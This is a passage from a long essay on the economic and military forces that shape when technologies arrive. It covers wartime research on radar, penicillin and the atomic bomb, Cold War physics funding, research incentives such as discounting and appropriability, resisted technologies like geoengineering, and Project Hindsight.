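That range is wide enough to support either the view that the early Royal Society was mostly practical or the opposite view, depending on which end is used. Some experiments are hard to classify. An experiment on air pressure might help a mining engineer design a pump, but the experimenter might only have wanted to know whether a vacuum was possible. Merton's count also has no comparison group, so it can't show what the same people would have studied in a country with no mines or navy.

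The historian A. R. Hall attacked the military part of the argument in *Ballistics in the Seventeenth Century* (1952). Mathematicians wrote a great deal about the paths of cannonballs, but Hall argued that gunners could not use this work. The balls fitted loosely in the barrels and the strength of gunpowder varied from batch to batch, so two shots fired the same way might land far apart. Gunners also mostly fired at targets close enough to aim at directly.

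The theory was also badly wrong for fast projectiles. Galileo had shown that without air a ball follows a parabola. If it leaves the gun at speed v and at an angle of 45 degrees, its range is

v² / g

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared. For a cannonball travelling at 400 metres a second, this gives a range of about 16 kilometres. Real cannon of the period reached perhaps three or four. Newton examined air resistance that grows with the square of the speed, which is much closer to the truth, but he did not get from it a method that a gunner could apply.

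Hall argued that so many authors put trajectories in books on gunnery because the mathematics made the subject look scientific. This is a good argument against the view that science met the needs of seventeenth-century armies. It is a weaker argument against the claim that military needs attracted scientists, because people work on what they expect to be useful, and a mathematician or his patron could easily have hoped for better shooting and been disappointed. But Hall's evidence means we can't infer that a physics book had a military purpose just because it discusses cannonballs.

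### Why rival states adopt what wins

Hessen and Merton were interested in what individual scientists studied. The political scientist Allan Dafoe's theory, military-economic adaptationism, is about whole societies. He explained it in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, when he was working on AI safety and governance at Google DeepMind.

Suppose one country adopts a new technology that most others ignore, and becomes richer or stronger as a result. It can now outcompete its neighbours, threaten them or take their territory. The neighbours must either adopt the technology too or lose resources to the country that has it. After enough rounds of this, the technology is everywhere, even if most people would have preferred to live without it. Dafoe argues that military and economic competition forces societies to take up the options that technology creates, in reply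 to critics of such theories who say that technology only makes those options available.

Dafoe's main example is Japan. Under the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled for about 250 years, the government brought gunmakers together and paid them not to make guns. In 1853 an American naval officer, Commodore Perry, arrived with steamships and heavy cannon to demand trade, and promised to come back with more ships. After about fifteen years of upheaval, a new government set out to learn everything it could about Western industry. Within decades Japan was a major military power. Dafoe probably exaggerates how far the Japanese had forgotten firearms, since many lords kept stocks of old matchlock guns. But the country had fallen far behind, which was safe only while the sea kept stronger powers away.

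Dafoe thinks historians who study inventions close up tend to miss this pressure. They read letters and meeting minutes and find people arguing about designs. Wars are rare over the short periods they study, but nearly every society faces one over several centuries. He compares the problem to explaining the height of the sea. People who study wind and falling stones can explain the ripples, but they would be wrong to dismiss someone who noticed that the water rises and falls with the moon.

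Competition can also work through anticipation. A government can imagine losing a war and reform in advance, just as aircraft designers can reject a bad wing by testing a model in a wind tunnel instead of crashing a plane. Dafoe takes another example from the historian Thomas Hughes. Britain long had small local power stations, which suited its tradition of local government, but war made the drawbacks of this arrangement hard to bear, and the country moved to a national grid.

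The theory is weakest where nobody feels threatened. Dafoe accepts that military competition has declined a lot, and a nuclear-armed country with friendly neighbours has considerable freedom to choose. He also acknowledges that the theory is hard to test because countries may act in anticipation of war. If a country adopts a technology in peacetime, we could explain it by fear of a future war or by its leaders' admiration for military power or economic growth.

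The theory has a bigger limitation as an account of which technologies come first, because it is mainly about which technologies spread once they exist. Perry's steamships explain why Japan industrialised, but others had already invented the steamship. Military rivalry can make a new technology arrive sooner only if a government foresees the advantage, pays for the research and has scientists who know enough to succeed.

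### The American wartime research office

The United States tested all of these conditions in the Second World War. Vannevar Bush, who later wrote the report on basic research, persuaded President Roosevelt to set up a civilian research committee in 1940. The next year it became part of the larger Office of Scientific Research and Development. By the end of the war, federal money made up over 80 percent of American spending on research and development, according to *The Science Before the War* (Mills and Mills, 2020).

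Bush reported to the president, not the generals. The armed services told the office what they needed, but civilian scientists ran its divisions and could start projects that no service had requested. This gave the people who knew what was technically possible a large say in priorities.

The office did most of its work through more than 2,000 contracts. Universities and firms kept their own staff and usually worked in their own laboratories. A contract typically named a problem to investigate, and the office repaid the costs plus an allowance for overheads. Many contracts also let firms keep the patents, as long as the government could use the inventions for free.

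In the previous section's formula, a firm compares its expected profit, p × V × M, with the cost of the research, C. Under these contracts the government paid C, so a contractor could take on a project with a low chance of success or no civilian market. The government still had to consider whether the project would work, but it valued success for military reasons and could afford to fund several approaches at once.

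Federal research money went mainly to organisations that were already strong. Mills and Mills cite figures from the historian Daniel Kevles showing that 66 percent of it went to 68 companies, and 40 percent to ten. These companies could start quickly because American industry had already expanded its laboratories, whose staff grew from 19,000 in 1927 to 44,000 in 1938.

Mills and Mills wrote their history to defend curiosity-driven research. They argue that the famous wartime inventions depended on earlier discoveries that scientists had made with no practical goal. Bush had said much the same, crediting "a large backlog of scientific data". That seems right about the early discoveries, but the war's contribution differed between radar, penicillin and the bomb.

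### Radar

Radar detects objects by bouncing radio waves off them. The physics behind it was decades old by the 1930s. Michael Faraday had shown that magnetism and electricity were connected, James Clerk Maxwell had developed the theory of electromagnetic waves in the 1860s, and Heinrich Hertz had later produced the waves in a laboratory. Guglielmo Marconi and others used them to communicate, and by the 1920s radio was a large industry.

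According to Mills and Mills, the British Air Ministry offered £1,000 for a "death ray" that could kill a sheep at a hundred yards, and in 1935 it asked the radio engineer Robert Watson-Watt whether such a weapon was possible. Watson-Watt had his assistant, Arnold Wilkins, calculate how much radio energy it would take to heat eight pints of water, about the volume of a person's blood, from 98 to 105 degrees Fahrenheit at a distance of one kilometre.

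The heat required is only about 74 kilojoules, which an electric kettle supplies in half a minute. But radio waves spread out. If a transmitter radiates equally in all directions, a target of one square metre a kilometre away receives less than a ten-millionth of the power. To deliver the heat in ten minutes, the transmitter would need about 1.5 gigawatts, the output of a large power station. A directional aerial would reduce this, but still to far more than the equipment of 1935 could produce.

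Wilkins then suggested using radio to find aircraft instead. He had once heard post office workers complain that passing planes disturbed their radio signals. Watson-Watt sent a memo to his superiors and received funding, and by the outbreak of war a chain of radar stations protected the British coast. The death ray the Air Ministry had asked for was physically unworkable, but radar met its broader need for air defence within a few years because the science and components already existed.

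The next obstacle was precision. Radio equipment could produce high power only at long wavelengths, so estimates of a plane's position could be off by miles. Early in the war, two physicists at the University of Birmingham built a cavity magnetron, a small device that produced powerful microwaves. Mills and Mills report that it had nearly a thousand times the output of a similar American device. Dozens of industrial laboratories had been looking for a source of shorter waves since the 1920s, but they wanted it for communications.

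The Birmingham physicists who developed the magnetron were working for the British navy, which wanted such a device, so the invention is poor evidence for leaving scientists to follow their curiosity. But an American group had come up with the idea independently, and there were less successful versions in Japan, Germany and Russia, which suggests that existing knowledge had put the invention within reach of several countries. All of them also had military reasons to look for it, so we can't fully separate the influence of existing knowledge from that of military need.

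Britain shared the magnetron with the United States in 1940. Bush's committee funded the Radiation Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to build radar around it, and the laboratory eventually employed almost 4,000 people. Mills and Mills put American spending on this radar at $1.5 billion, three-quarters of the cost of the atomic bomb. Most of that must have paid for equipment, since all of the wartime office's research cost only about half a billion dollars. Within about five years, this spending had turned one new component into a range of working systems for finding aircraft and submarines.

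### Penicillin

Penicillin's early history had little to do with war. In 1928 Alexander Fleming, a bacteriologist in London, noticed that a mould had killed the bacteria around it on a laboratory dish. He published the observation, but he could not purify the active substance, and few people followed it up. The need for such a drug was already great, as infected wounds and pneumonia killed people in every country.

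Howard Florey and Ernst Chain began studying penicillin at Oxford at the end of the 1930s, largely out of scientific interest in substances that microbes produce. In May 1940 their team infected eight mice with deadly bacteria and treated four of them with penicillin. By the next morning only the treated mice were alive. In 1941 the team gave the drug to a policeman with a severe infection. He began to recover, but the supply ran out and he died.

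Before American money arrived, scientists knew that penicillin worked and could purify small amounts, but they did not know how to make enough of it. Florey took the problem to the United States in 1941, and researchers at a Department of Agriculture laboratory in Peoria, Illinois, found that the mould grew well in a cheap by-product of maize processing. They also found a much more productive strain on a melon. Drug companies learned to grow the mould in deep tanks, while the wartime office's medical committee organised trials and brought the companies together. The government allowed rival firms to share results and helped to get factories built. American production rose more than 300-fold, from about 21 billion units in 1943 to more than 6,800 billion in 1945.

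The wartime office also paid chemists to synthesize penicillin, and many people expected this to replace production from mould. Hundreds of chemists in America and Britain worked on it, but they failed because the molecule was too fragile for their methods. John Sheehan achieved a practical laboratory synthesis only in 1957, and manufacturers still rely on mould. Fermentation had the same sponsor and was just as urgent, but it succeeded because engineers could improve it step by step, whereas synthesis required new chemistry.

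### The atomic bomb

The bomb depended on much more recent science than radar did, from researchers who had not set out to make a weapon. In 1934 Enrico Fermi's group in Rome bombarded uranium with neutrons, particles found in atomic nuclei, and thought they had made a heavier element. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Germany realised in late 1938 that the uranium nucleus had split. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch explained how, and saw that the split released a lot of energy. Niels Bohr then worked out that the nuclei that split were those of a rare form of uranium, uranium-235.

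Mills and Mills trace the story back much further, to a botanist who watched pollen grains jiggle in water in 1827 and to Einstein's explanation of the movement in 1905. These discoveries helped convince scientists that atoms exist. But the earlier a discovery on the list, the less it helps explain the timing, because the same background led to most of modern physics and chemistry. Fission, the splitting of uranium, was the last big missing piece, and after 1938 physicists in several countries clearly saw that a bomb might be possible.

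Niels Bohr warned that building an atomic bomb would take the entire effort of a nation. Vannevar Bush at first doubted that it was worth trying, but changed his mind in 1941 as evidence accumulated. President Roosevelt approved a full-scale programme by June 1942. The army took over construction, and the programme cost about $2 billion. Much of the money went on enormous plants to separate uranium-235 and to make plutonium, another material that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction.

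The government paid for both materials because nobody could be sure which would work. This proved wise in 1944, when physicists discovered that plutonium from the new reactors would go off too early in the simple bomb they had planned. They switched to a much harder design that squeezed the plutonium with explosives, and tested it successfully a year later. So the wartime programme had to produce new science as well as factories, but its managers knew fairly precisely what they needed to find out.

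Germany provides a rough comparison. Its scientists had discovered fission, and they began work on uranium in 1939 using the same published physics. In 1942 the German authorities decided that a bomb would not be ready in time to affect the war, and they kept the project small. It never produced a working reactor. Money wasn't the only difference, because Germany had also driven many of its best physicists into exile and was short of materials. Still, it's hard to believe that the United States would have had a bomb in 1945 on a budget like Germany's.

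In all three programmes, the earliest discoveries owed little or nothing to military demand. Wartime money then had its largest effects where scientists could already describe what they needed, whether a shorter wavelength, a higher yield of mould or tens of kilograms of uranium-235. Even then, results sometimes came too late. The army also paid for ENIAC, an early electronic computer for calculating the paths of shells, but its builders finished it months after the war ended.

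### Effects on later research

Defence research could help civilian technology by training people and producing knowledge that others can use. It could also hold civilian technology back by hiring scientists who would otherwise have worked on it. We can't judge the overall effect from the three wartime programmes, because we don't know what their staff would have done in peacetime.

In *America, Jump-Started* (2023), Daniel Gross and Bhaven Sampat studied the lasting effects of the wartime office. They identified the patents that came from its contracts and sorted them by technology and county. They then compared patenting over time in counties where the office had supported a large share of the work in a given technology with patenting in counties where it had supported little.

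Places that received more wartime support pulled ahead after the war and were still ahead around 1970, long after the contracts had ended. They also gained more high-technology firms and jobs. Gross and Sampat think that researchers and firms attracted one another, so temporary support had a permanent effect. This resembles Hötte's finding that industries with many patents tend to get further ahead.

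The office chose capable contractors, so some of these places might have done well anyway. Gross and Sampat partly addressed this by checking whether those places were already growing faster before the war. Local growth could also come at the expense of other places, as when an engineer moves from Ohio to Boston. But they found that American invention as a whole shifted towards the technologies the office had funded, which relocation alone would not explain.

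Enrico Moretti, Claudia Steinwender and John Van Reenen's *The Intellectual Spoils of War?* examines whether government-funded research replaces private research or adds to it. It uses data from more recent decades on industries in many rich countries and on individual firms in France. A simple correlation between the two kinds of research would mislead, because governments may favour industries that are already promising.

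Moretti and his colleagues avoided this problem by using changes in national defence budgets. When a country increases its defence research, perhaps after a terrorist attack, aerospace firms can expect to get much more of the money than textile firms. The size of the increase has little to do with whether aerospace has just made a breakthrough. So they used each industry's usual share to predict how much extra money it would get, and then checked how companies' own research spending changed.

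A 10 percent increase in government-funded research raised privately funded research in the same industry or firm by roughly 5 percent. For example, if an industry had $1 billion of government-funded research and $4 billion of privately funded research, an extra $100 million from the government would lead companies to spend about $200 million more of their own money.

Some of the effect also spilled over to other countries, where private research in the same industry increased. Productivity rose as well. These results make it unlikely that defence money merely displaces research the same firms would have done anyway. They don't rule out losses in other industries, which might have used the same engineers. They also come from fields where firms already do research, so they may not apply to a technology with almost no existing industry.

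### Did Cold War money change physics?

Bush wanted a single civilian foundation to support basic research after the war. Senator Harley Kilgore wanted one too, but he hoped it would direct research towards social needs, and he worried that large companies controlled too much science. Congress argued for years, and by the time Truman signed the law creating the National Science Foundation in 1950, the navy's research office and the Atomic Energy Commission had much bigger budgets than the new foundation. Around then, nearly all federal money for university research in the physical sciences came from the military or the commission.

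The historian Paul Forman argued in *Behind Quantum Electronics* (1987) that military funding changed physics itself. In his view, American physicists believed they were following their own curiosity, but they increasingly worked on techniques and devices that suited their sponsors. They became very good at controlling and using atoms, and gave less attention to understanding nature for its own sake.

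The maser, a device that amplifies microwaves and a forerunner of the laser, fits Forman's argument. Charles Townes, who had worked on radar during the war, thought of it in 1951 while in Washington for a meeting of a navy committee on very short radio waves. The navy hoped to use such waves for communication and radar, while Townes wanted to study molecules with them. Both benefited from the work, and Townes shared a Nobel Prize for it in 1964.

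Daniel Kevles disagreed with Forman in *Cold War and Hot Physics* (1990). He accepted that military funding was extensive and affected which fields grew, but he thought Forman was comparing real physics with an imaginary, purer version that physicists would supposedly have pursued if left alone. Physics had always drawn on the technology and interests of its time. Physicists also helped decide what the military wanted, since they sat on its committees and told it what was possible.

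This dispute is partly about values. Forman thought physicists had given up some of their independence, while Kevles was less sure that they had lost anything they once had. They disagreed less about the facts, since both thought that money helped determine which parts of physics grew. It is much harder to say which discoveries failed to happen, because neither historian could observe a Cold War without military funding.

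The British physicist Richard Jones describes the freedom of academic scientists in this period as a reward for winning the last war and a way to secure their help with the next one. A few people had this freedom, but many more did directed work in government laboratories and defence establishments. Jones recommends the historian David Edgerton's *Warfare State*, which makes a similar case about Britain. Edgerton argues that historians have focused too much on universities and too little on the military and industrial laboratories where the state spent most of its research money.

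Academic physicists and defence researchers also mixed. Students of academic physicists took jobs in defence laboratories, and leading theorists such as Murray Gell-Mann spent summers working on classified problems for the American military. Radio astronomers started out with surplus wartime electronics, and Jones notes that their methods were rather similar to those used to eavesdrop on satellite telephone calls.

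Jones applies the same argument to Fermilab, a laboratory near Chicago that studies subatomic particles. When a senator asked what it contributed to the defence of the country, its director, Robert Wilson, answered that it contributed nothing except to make the country worth defending. Jones finds this disingenuous, because without the Cold War there would have been no Fermilab. He may be right about Fermilab, but European governments paid for a similar laboratory, CERN, which did no military research. National prestige and a wish to keep scientists from leaving for America were reason enough for them to fund it.

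## Where expected gains fail to attract effort

Drug companies developed more drugs for middle-aged people as the baby boomers aged, and governments at war paid for radar and the atomic bomb. But some results that would be enormously valuable attract very little research. The scientists who could do the work may be busy with something else and expensive to redirect. The payoff may be too far away, or the developer may be unable to keep enough of it. Laws, moral objections or fear may also deter people. The explanation matters because in some of these cases the funder never had much to gain.

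### The cost of redirecting scientists

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research, let many scientists propose their own topics. They also run competitions for research on narrow subjects such as brain tumours in children, typically setting aside $2–3 million for each competition. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, used these competitions to estimate how much money it takes to change what a scientist studies.

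He first needed a measure of how far each competition was from a scientist's past work. Myers took an algorithm that the National Library of Medicine uses to find related articles. It scores the similarity of two documents, a and b, by adding up over all topics j:

Sim(a, b) = Σ w(j, a) × w(j, b), where w(j, x) = λ(j, x) × √(1 / f(j))

Here f is how common the topic is across all documents, and λ is larger when document x mentions the topic more often. Two documents therefore get a high score if both often mention a rare topic. A shared topic that is a hundred times rarer than another adds a hundred times as much to the score, other things being equal.

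Myers then found that the amount of money on offer influenced which scientists applied, but how close the topic was to their own research mattered much more. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top percentile for similarity had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

Myers used these choices to work out how scientists traded money against changes of topic. They needed about four times as much expected funding to accept a project one standard deviation less similar to their past work. In an early abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), Myers put the extra funding at $1 million a year and called the change "qualitatively small". Myers gives the example of virologists who have just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. For them, one standard deviation is about the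 difference between moving on to a dengue vaccine in monkeys and to a vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV.

Myers (2019) reports in *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented* that scientists would expect roughly $4 million to change their topic by 30 percent, a shift that is common in the data. That is much more than the NIH awards under any of its common grants. He also compared winners with applicants whose proposals were equally good but who had worse odds because of unrelated budget limits. The winners published more, and their papers were closer to the target topic, but both effects faded after four or five years.

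These figures may overstate the usual cost. NIH staff told Myers that they often use targeted competitions to fill gaps, and scientists probably like those topics less than average. He also found that targeted grants seem to attract more productive scientists, which may more than make up for the extra expense. And his estimates apply to scientists who already have a laboratory and a specialism. A government that trains students in a new field doesn't have to pay anyone to switch, though it has to wait for them to qualify.

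Researchers also have reason to fear that their work will suffer if they move to a new area. In *The Pivot Penalty in Research* (Nature, 2025), Ryan Hill and colleagues measured how far millions of papers were from their authors' earlier work by comparing the journals cited in each. About 7 percent of the papers closest to their authors' previous research became highly cited, against about 2 percent of those furthest from it. Patents showed a similar pattern, and the penalty for moving has grown over the past five decades.

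Scientists might change field because their work is already going badly, which would produce the same pattern. Hill and colleagues therefore studied scientists whom outside events had pushed or pulled in a new direction, including those who turned to Covid-19, and still found a substantial penalty. A reviewer wrote in *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025) that the timing of rewards and changing journal preferences might explain some of the penalty, and that the benefits of switching needed more attention. Citations are also a poor guide to social value, because an average paper on an urgent and neglected problem could easily be worth more than an excellent one on a crowded topic.

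Early evidence suggests that AI is not making unfamiliar fields easier to enter, though it might yet do so. FQxI's *Risky Business* describes a study of 41 million papers by James Evans and colleagues. They found that scientists who used AI published over three times as many articles, but that the tools favoured established fields over new ideas. The study came out in January 2026, so its data predate the much stronger models released since.

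### The response to Covid-19

During the pandemic, medical researchers changed direction far more than one might expect from Myers's estimates. *What Drives Innovation?* (Agarwal and Gaule, 2022) compared this response with the usual relationship between a disease's market size and the number of clinical trials.

One study measured the market for each of 75 diseases by its deaths, giving more weight to deaths in richer countries. A 1 percent larger market was associated with 0.43 percent more new trials. At that rate, a disease with twice the market gets only about 35 percent more trials, and one with ten times the market gets about 2.7 times as many. Most earlier studies also found a much less than proportional response to market size, though Acemoglu and Linn's work on new drugs did not.

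Agarwal and Gaule could not establish why diseases with large markets attract so little extra research. They suggest that good ideas or skilled people may be scarce, or that managers dislike staking too much on one disease. They also think companies may expect trouble if they charge high prices for something nearly everyone needs. Johnson & Johnson and AstraZeneca promised not to profit from their COVID-19 vaccines during the pandemic.

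Assuming that Covid-19 would have killed about 30 million people if nobody had tried to control it, a market of that size would normally have led to about 150 trials in 2020, but researchers started 1,433. Under other assumptions about the death toll and the usual response, the actual number was between 4 and 26 times the expected one.

Part of the gap arises because the definition of the market left out the cost of lockdowns, which gave governments a much stronger reason to pay for research than drug sales gave companies. Covid-19 was also new, so nobody had yet tried the obvious ideas. The result therefore shows that market size is a poor measure of perceived gain in an emergency, not that researchers ignored incentives.

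Universities, hospitals and other public bodies ran about 70 percent of Covid-19 trials, although they had already run about 60 percent of all trials in 2019. A publicly funded British trial found that dexamethasone, an existing steroid, cut deaths among patients on ventilators by up to a third. *The COVID-19 innovation system* describes how governments moved funding towards late-stage development and manufacturing, and how purchase agreements replaced patents as the main incentive for large companies.

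American and Chinese vaccine candidates moved about two months faster than others, according to the working paper version of Agarwal and Gaule's *What Drives Innovation?* (2021). Agarwal and Gaule thought early government support might explain the difference, since developers everywhere could hope to sell to the same world market. Companies also got vaccines into preclinical development faster than public institutions did.

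Agarwal and Gaule report that trials for other diseases fell by around 10 percent in the middle of 2020, but by less than 2 percent over the whole year. The total number of new trials rose by 38 percent.

This is compatible with Myers's results, because a hospital can test an existing drug on a new group of patients much more easily than a laboratory can change its subject. Only about 12 percent of the Covid-19 trials had sponsors with earlier trials on respiratory infections. But many of the vaccine developers who started early had already worked on Ebola or on SARS, which is caused by a related coronavirus. The count of trials also includes many that taught doctors very little.

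### Payoffs that are far away

Even if the right scientists are available, a funder will usually pay less for a result that comes later. A firm that can earn 7 percent a year elsewhere would have to give up that return to invest in research. The present value of a payment F that arrives after t years, at a yearly discount rate r, is

F / (1 + r)^t

| Years until a payment of $1 billion | Present value at 7 percent |
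|---|---|
| 5 | $713 million |
| 20 | $258 million |
| 100 | $1.15 million |

At a 7 percent discount rate, a firm that was certain to receive $1 billion in a century should spend no more than $1.15 million on it today. Making the prize a hundred times larger would raise that limit to $115 million. Keeping the original prize but lowering the discount rate to 2 percent would raise it to $138 million. For very distant projects, who the funder is can matter more than how large the benefit will be. Discounting alone would make it hard to commercially finance a probe that spends decades flying to another star.

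Budish, Roin and Williams (2015), in *Do firms underinvest in long-term research?*, looked for the effect of delay in cancer trials. To get a drug approved, a company often has to show that it helps patients live longer. This may take only a few years to test in patients with late-stage cancer, but it can take much longer in patients with early-stage cancer or in healthy people hoping to avoid the disease.

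Delay also shortens the time the company can sell a drug under patent. A patent normally lasts 20 years from filing, and companies usually file before they start testing drugs in people. Suppose a drug would earn $100 million a year while its patent lasted. If it went on sale three years after filing, the remaining 17 years of sales would have a present value of about $797 million at 7 percent. If it went on sale 18 years after filing, only two years of protection would remain, and those sales would be worth about $53 million. With 17 years of protection still left at that point, they would be worth $289 million.

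Consistent with this, Budish and colleagues found that researchers had run more than 17,000 trials for patients whose cancer had come back, but only about 500 on preventing cancer. That comparison alone proves little, because prevention might be scientifically harder, or dying patients might be willing to pay more.

Leukaemia and other blood cancers provide a better test. Regulators often accept blood counts as evidence that a treatment works, so trials can be short even when patients live a long time. In these cancers, longer survival was not associated with less research. The bias towards short trials was also stronger with private funding than with public funding. Both comparisons are good evidence that delay itself discourages companies. Budish and colleagues estimated that Americans diagnosed with cancer in a single year, 2003, lost about 890,000 years of life as a result.

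They consider two causes, the fixed length of patents and short-termism, meaning that managers care less about distant profits than they should. Their evidence doesn't cleanly separate the two. As possible remedies, they discuss accepting earlier signs of success in trials, subsidising long projects and redesigning patents.

### Benefits that the developer cannot keep

A research result can be valuable and quick to reach but still unprofitable for the firm that produces it. The economist Richard Nelson explained why in *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research* (1959). A firm that does basic research can't predict what it will find, and much of what it finds may be useful only in industries where it has no business. It usually can't patent a fact about nature, and its rivals can learn the fact from a journal. The firm could keep its results secret, but that would be wasteful, because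 others could use them without reducing what the firm knows.

Nelson therefore concluded, as Bush had, that firms would do too little basic research. He expected the exceptions to be large companies with many product lines, because they have more chances to use a surprising result. General Electric, which paid for Langmuir's work on surfaces, was such a company. Firms also do some basic research because they need staff who can understand other people's discoveries.

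Kenneth Arrow made a more general argument at the conference where Schmookler presented his railroad results. In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), he pointed out that information is hard to sell because buyers can't tell what it is worth until they have seen it, and by then they have it for free. Because copying costs almost nothing, society gains most if everyone can use an invention without paying, but then the inventor can't recover the cost of developing it. A patent lets the inventor charge, but it keeps some people from using the invention. Investors also can't fully insure against failed research, because researchers would then have less reason to succeed. Arrow thought that governments or other bodies that don't depend on profit would have to pay for much of the research.

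Suppose a research project costs $500 million and has a 20 percent chance of producing a discovery worth $10 billion to the public. The expected benefit is $2 billion, four times the cost. But a firm that could keep only a tenth of the benefit would expect to take in $200 million, so it would lose $300 million on average.

Malaria kills about 600,000 people a year, most of them young children in Africa. Their families and governments can't pay much, so there is little economic demand despite the vast need. Aid agencies, the main customers for a malaria vaccine, may press the company that develops one for a price that barely covers manufacturing. *Why is repositioning public health innovation towards a social paradigm necessary?* attributes the neglect of malaria to this lack of income.

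The drug company GSK had a candidate malaria vaccine with modest, short-term effects but set it aside for 15 years, according to *Making Practical Markets for Vaccines*. It apparently began trials only because outside funders paid for them. The essay uses this case to question some economists' preference for promising to buy future vaccines. It also cites Amy Finkelstein's estimate that companies spend an extra 6 cents a year on research for each extra dollar of expected yearly revenue from a vaccine. Large firms responded mainly by testing vaccines already discovered.

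*A Window of Opportunity* quotes Jim Yong Kim, a former president of the World Bank, as saying that HIV had much better drugs than tuberculosis or malaria "because there is a market in the United States and Europe". This is too simple for malaria, whose parasite changes form several times inside the body and is a difficult target for a vaccine. Malaria also has a very effective drug, artemisinin. It came from a secret military programme that China began in 1967, when malaria was disabling the soldiers of its ally North Vietnam. The disease had always been common among the poor, but now a government that could fund the research badly wanted a cure.

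A long wait for a vaccine isn't always a sign of this problem. Ebola's first authorised vaccine came 43 years after scientists discovered the virus. *The COVID‐19 pandemic and long‐term incentives for developing vaccines* offers an explanation other than weak patents: outbreaks infected few people, and health workers could contain them more cheaply than companies could develop a vaccine.

### Technologies that people resisted

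Some people think that only the obstacles discussed so far, costs and missing profits, can hold a technology back for long. Mechanize, an AI company, has written that humanity will develop "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order" whatever choices we make. The Cosmos Institute quotes this passage and disputes it.

Katja Grace, founder of the research group AI Impacts, has collected possible counterexamples with her colleagues. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases where someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because it would harm others. Grace's list includes human genetic engineering, recreational drug research and trials that deliberately infect volunteers. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, drew lessons from case studies that included geoengineering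 and nuclear power.

Geoengineering here mainly means spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the Earth, as large volcanic eruptions do naturally. Estimates often put the cost at only a few billion dollars a year. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* values the benefit at $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century. Yet scientists have done very few outdoor experiments. In 2021, a Harvard team wanted to fly a balloon over Sweden to test its equipment, without releasing any particles. Environmental groups and the Saami Council, which represents the region's indigenous Saami people, objected, and Harvard abandoned the project in 2024.

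One reply is that no company or country could simply collect the trillions of dollars in expected gains. A company couldn't charge for a cooler climate because everyone would benefit whether or not they paid, and a country that acted alone might be blamed for the next drought. This explains the lack of commercial investment better than the lack of research, because a large country could gain far more than a few experiments would cost. The benefit is also uncertain, partly because opponents have stopped experiments that would help measure it. The restraint may be temporary, since in 2025 a British government research agency announced about £57 million for research on cooling the climate, including small outdoor tests.

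Utilities were obvious customers for nuclear power because they could sell the electricity. American companies ordered many reactors in the 1960s and early 1970s, but none ordered between 1979 and the early 2000s went into service. Public opposition grew, especially after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, and safety rules made construction slower and more expensive.

The argument that the gains were smaller than they looked is stronger for nuclear power. Demand for electricity grew more slowly after the 1973 oil crisis, interest rates rose, and utilities were already cancelling reactors before the accident. It is hard to say how much of the rising cost of reactors came from regulation and how much from bad management or real safety needs.

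Finished reactors make a better test, because their owners have already paid for construction. Austria completed one at Zwentendorf, but voters narrowly rejected nuclear power in 1978 and the reactor never opened. Germany closed its last three working reactors in 2023, soon after a severe energy crisis. In both countries people gave up a usable source of electricity mainly because they considered it dangerous. But nuclear power had worked since the 1950s, so these decisions affected how widely countries used it, not when it first arrived.

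Grace's collection doesn't show how common such restraint is, because she and her colleagues searched for examples of it. They may also have missed many cases, since people who decide not to start a project rarely leave much of a record.

### Which obstacles count against the incentive argument

Companies still follow their incentives when they discount distant returns or avoid inventions because they can capture too little of the benefit. For example, a company may neglect research on malaria or cancer prevention because it would lose money. Short-termism is an exception if managers pass up projects that would have made money for their own shareholders.

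The cost of redirecting scientists counts partly against the view that expected gains determine which technologies come first. A large enough reward can cover that cost, as it did in the pandemic. But the response to a new need also depends on which specialists already exist, and some of them entered their fields out of curiosity. Two equally profitable technologies could arrive decades apart because scientists happened to be trained in a field close to only one of them.

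Resistance from law, norms or fear is the most direct evidence against the incentive theory. Politicians who fear protests are also following incentives, but if every motive counts as an incentive, the theory no longer predicts anything. If the theory covers only money, power and security, Austria's unused reactor is a clear exception, though only to the claim that people will use whatever pays. Geoengineering is more relevant to the order in which technologies arrive, because opposition stopped people from doing the research.

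## What research without a practical goal contributes

In 1934 the American surgeon John Gibbon started building a machine to take over from a patient's heart and lungs during an operation. Surgeons badly needed one because they could do very little inside a beating heart. But blood clots when it leaves the body and would have clogged any pump. Physiologists studying how clotting works had found heparin, which prevents it, and pure heparin became available the year Gibbon began. Comroe and Dripps (1974), in *Ben Franklin and Open Heart Surgery*, did not think the timing was a coincidence. Even with heparin, Gibbon did not operate successfully with his machine until 1953.

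From the mid-1960s, American researchers tried to measure how often a need has to wait for knowledge in this way. They traced finished technologies back to the discoveries and inventions behind them and counted what share came from people with no practical aim. Their answers ranged from less than 1 percent to about 70 percent.

### Project Hindsight

The US Department of Defense spent about $10 billion on science and technology between 1945 and 1963, and officials wanted to know what the money had produced. In 1965 the department's head of research ordered a study called Project Hindsight. Teams of department scientists and engineers examined 20 weapons and other pieces of equipment, including the Polaris and Minuteman missiles, a torpedo, a howitzer and a transport plane. They looked for knowledge that engineers had not used in the previous system of the same kind, then used documents and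 interviews to trace each piece to the people who first had the idea and showed that it could work.

The teams called each of these steps an event and described 710 of them. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering's *Project HINDSIGHT* (1969) classed 91 percent as technology and 9 percent as science. Nearly all the science was "directed", meaning the scientists were working on a problem someone had given them. Undirected research accounted for 0.2 percent, or one or two events.

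The first results, released in 1966, alarmed supporters of basic research. That year, President Johnson was saying of medical research that "the time has come to zero in on the targets". According to IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2019), the National Science Foundation (NSF) had expressed concern even before the release.

The method made a low figure likely. The teams ignored anything before 1945, so the laws of Newton and Maxwell did not count, although missile engineers used them. They also left out whatever a new weapon had in common with its predecessor. In *Project Hindsight*, Sherwin and Isenson reported that only 10 percent of the innovations they counted already existed when engineers designed the earlier system.

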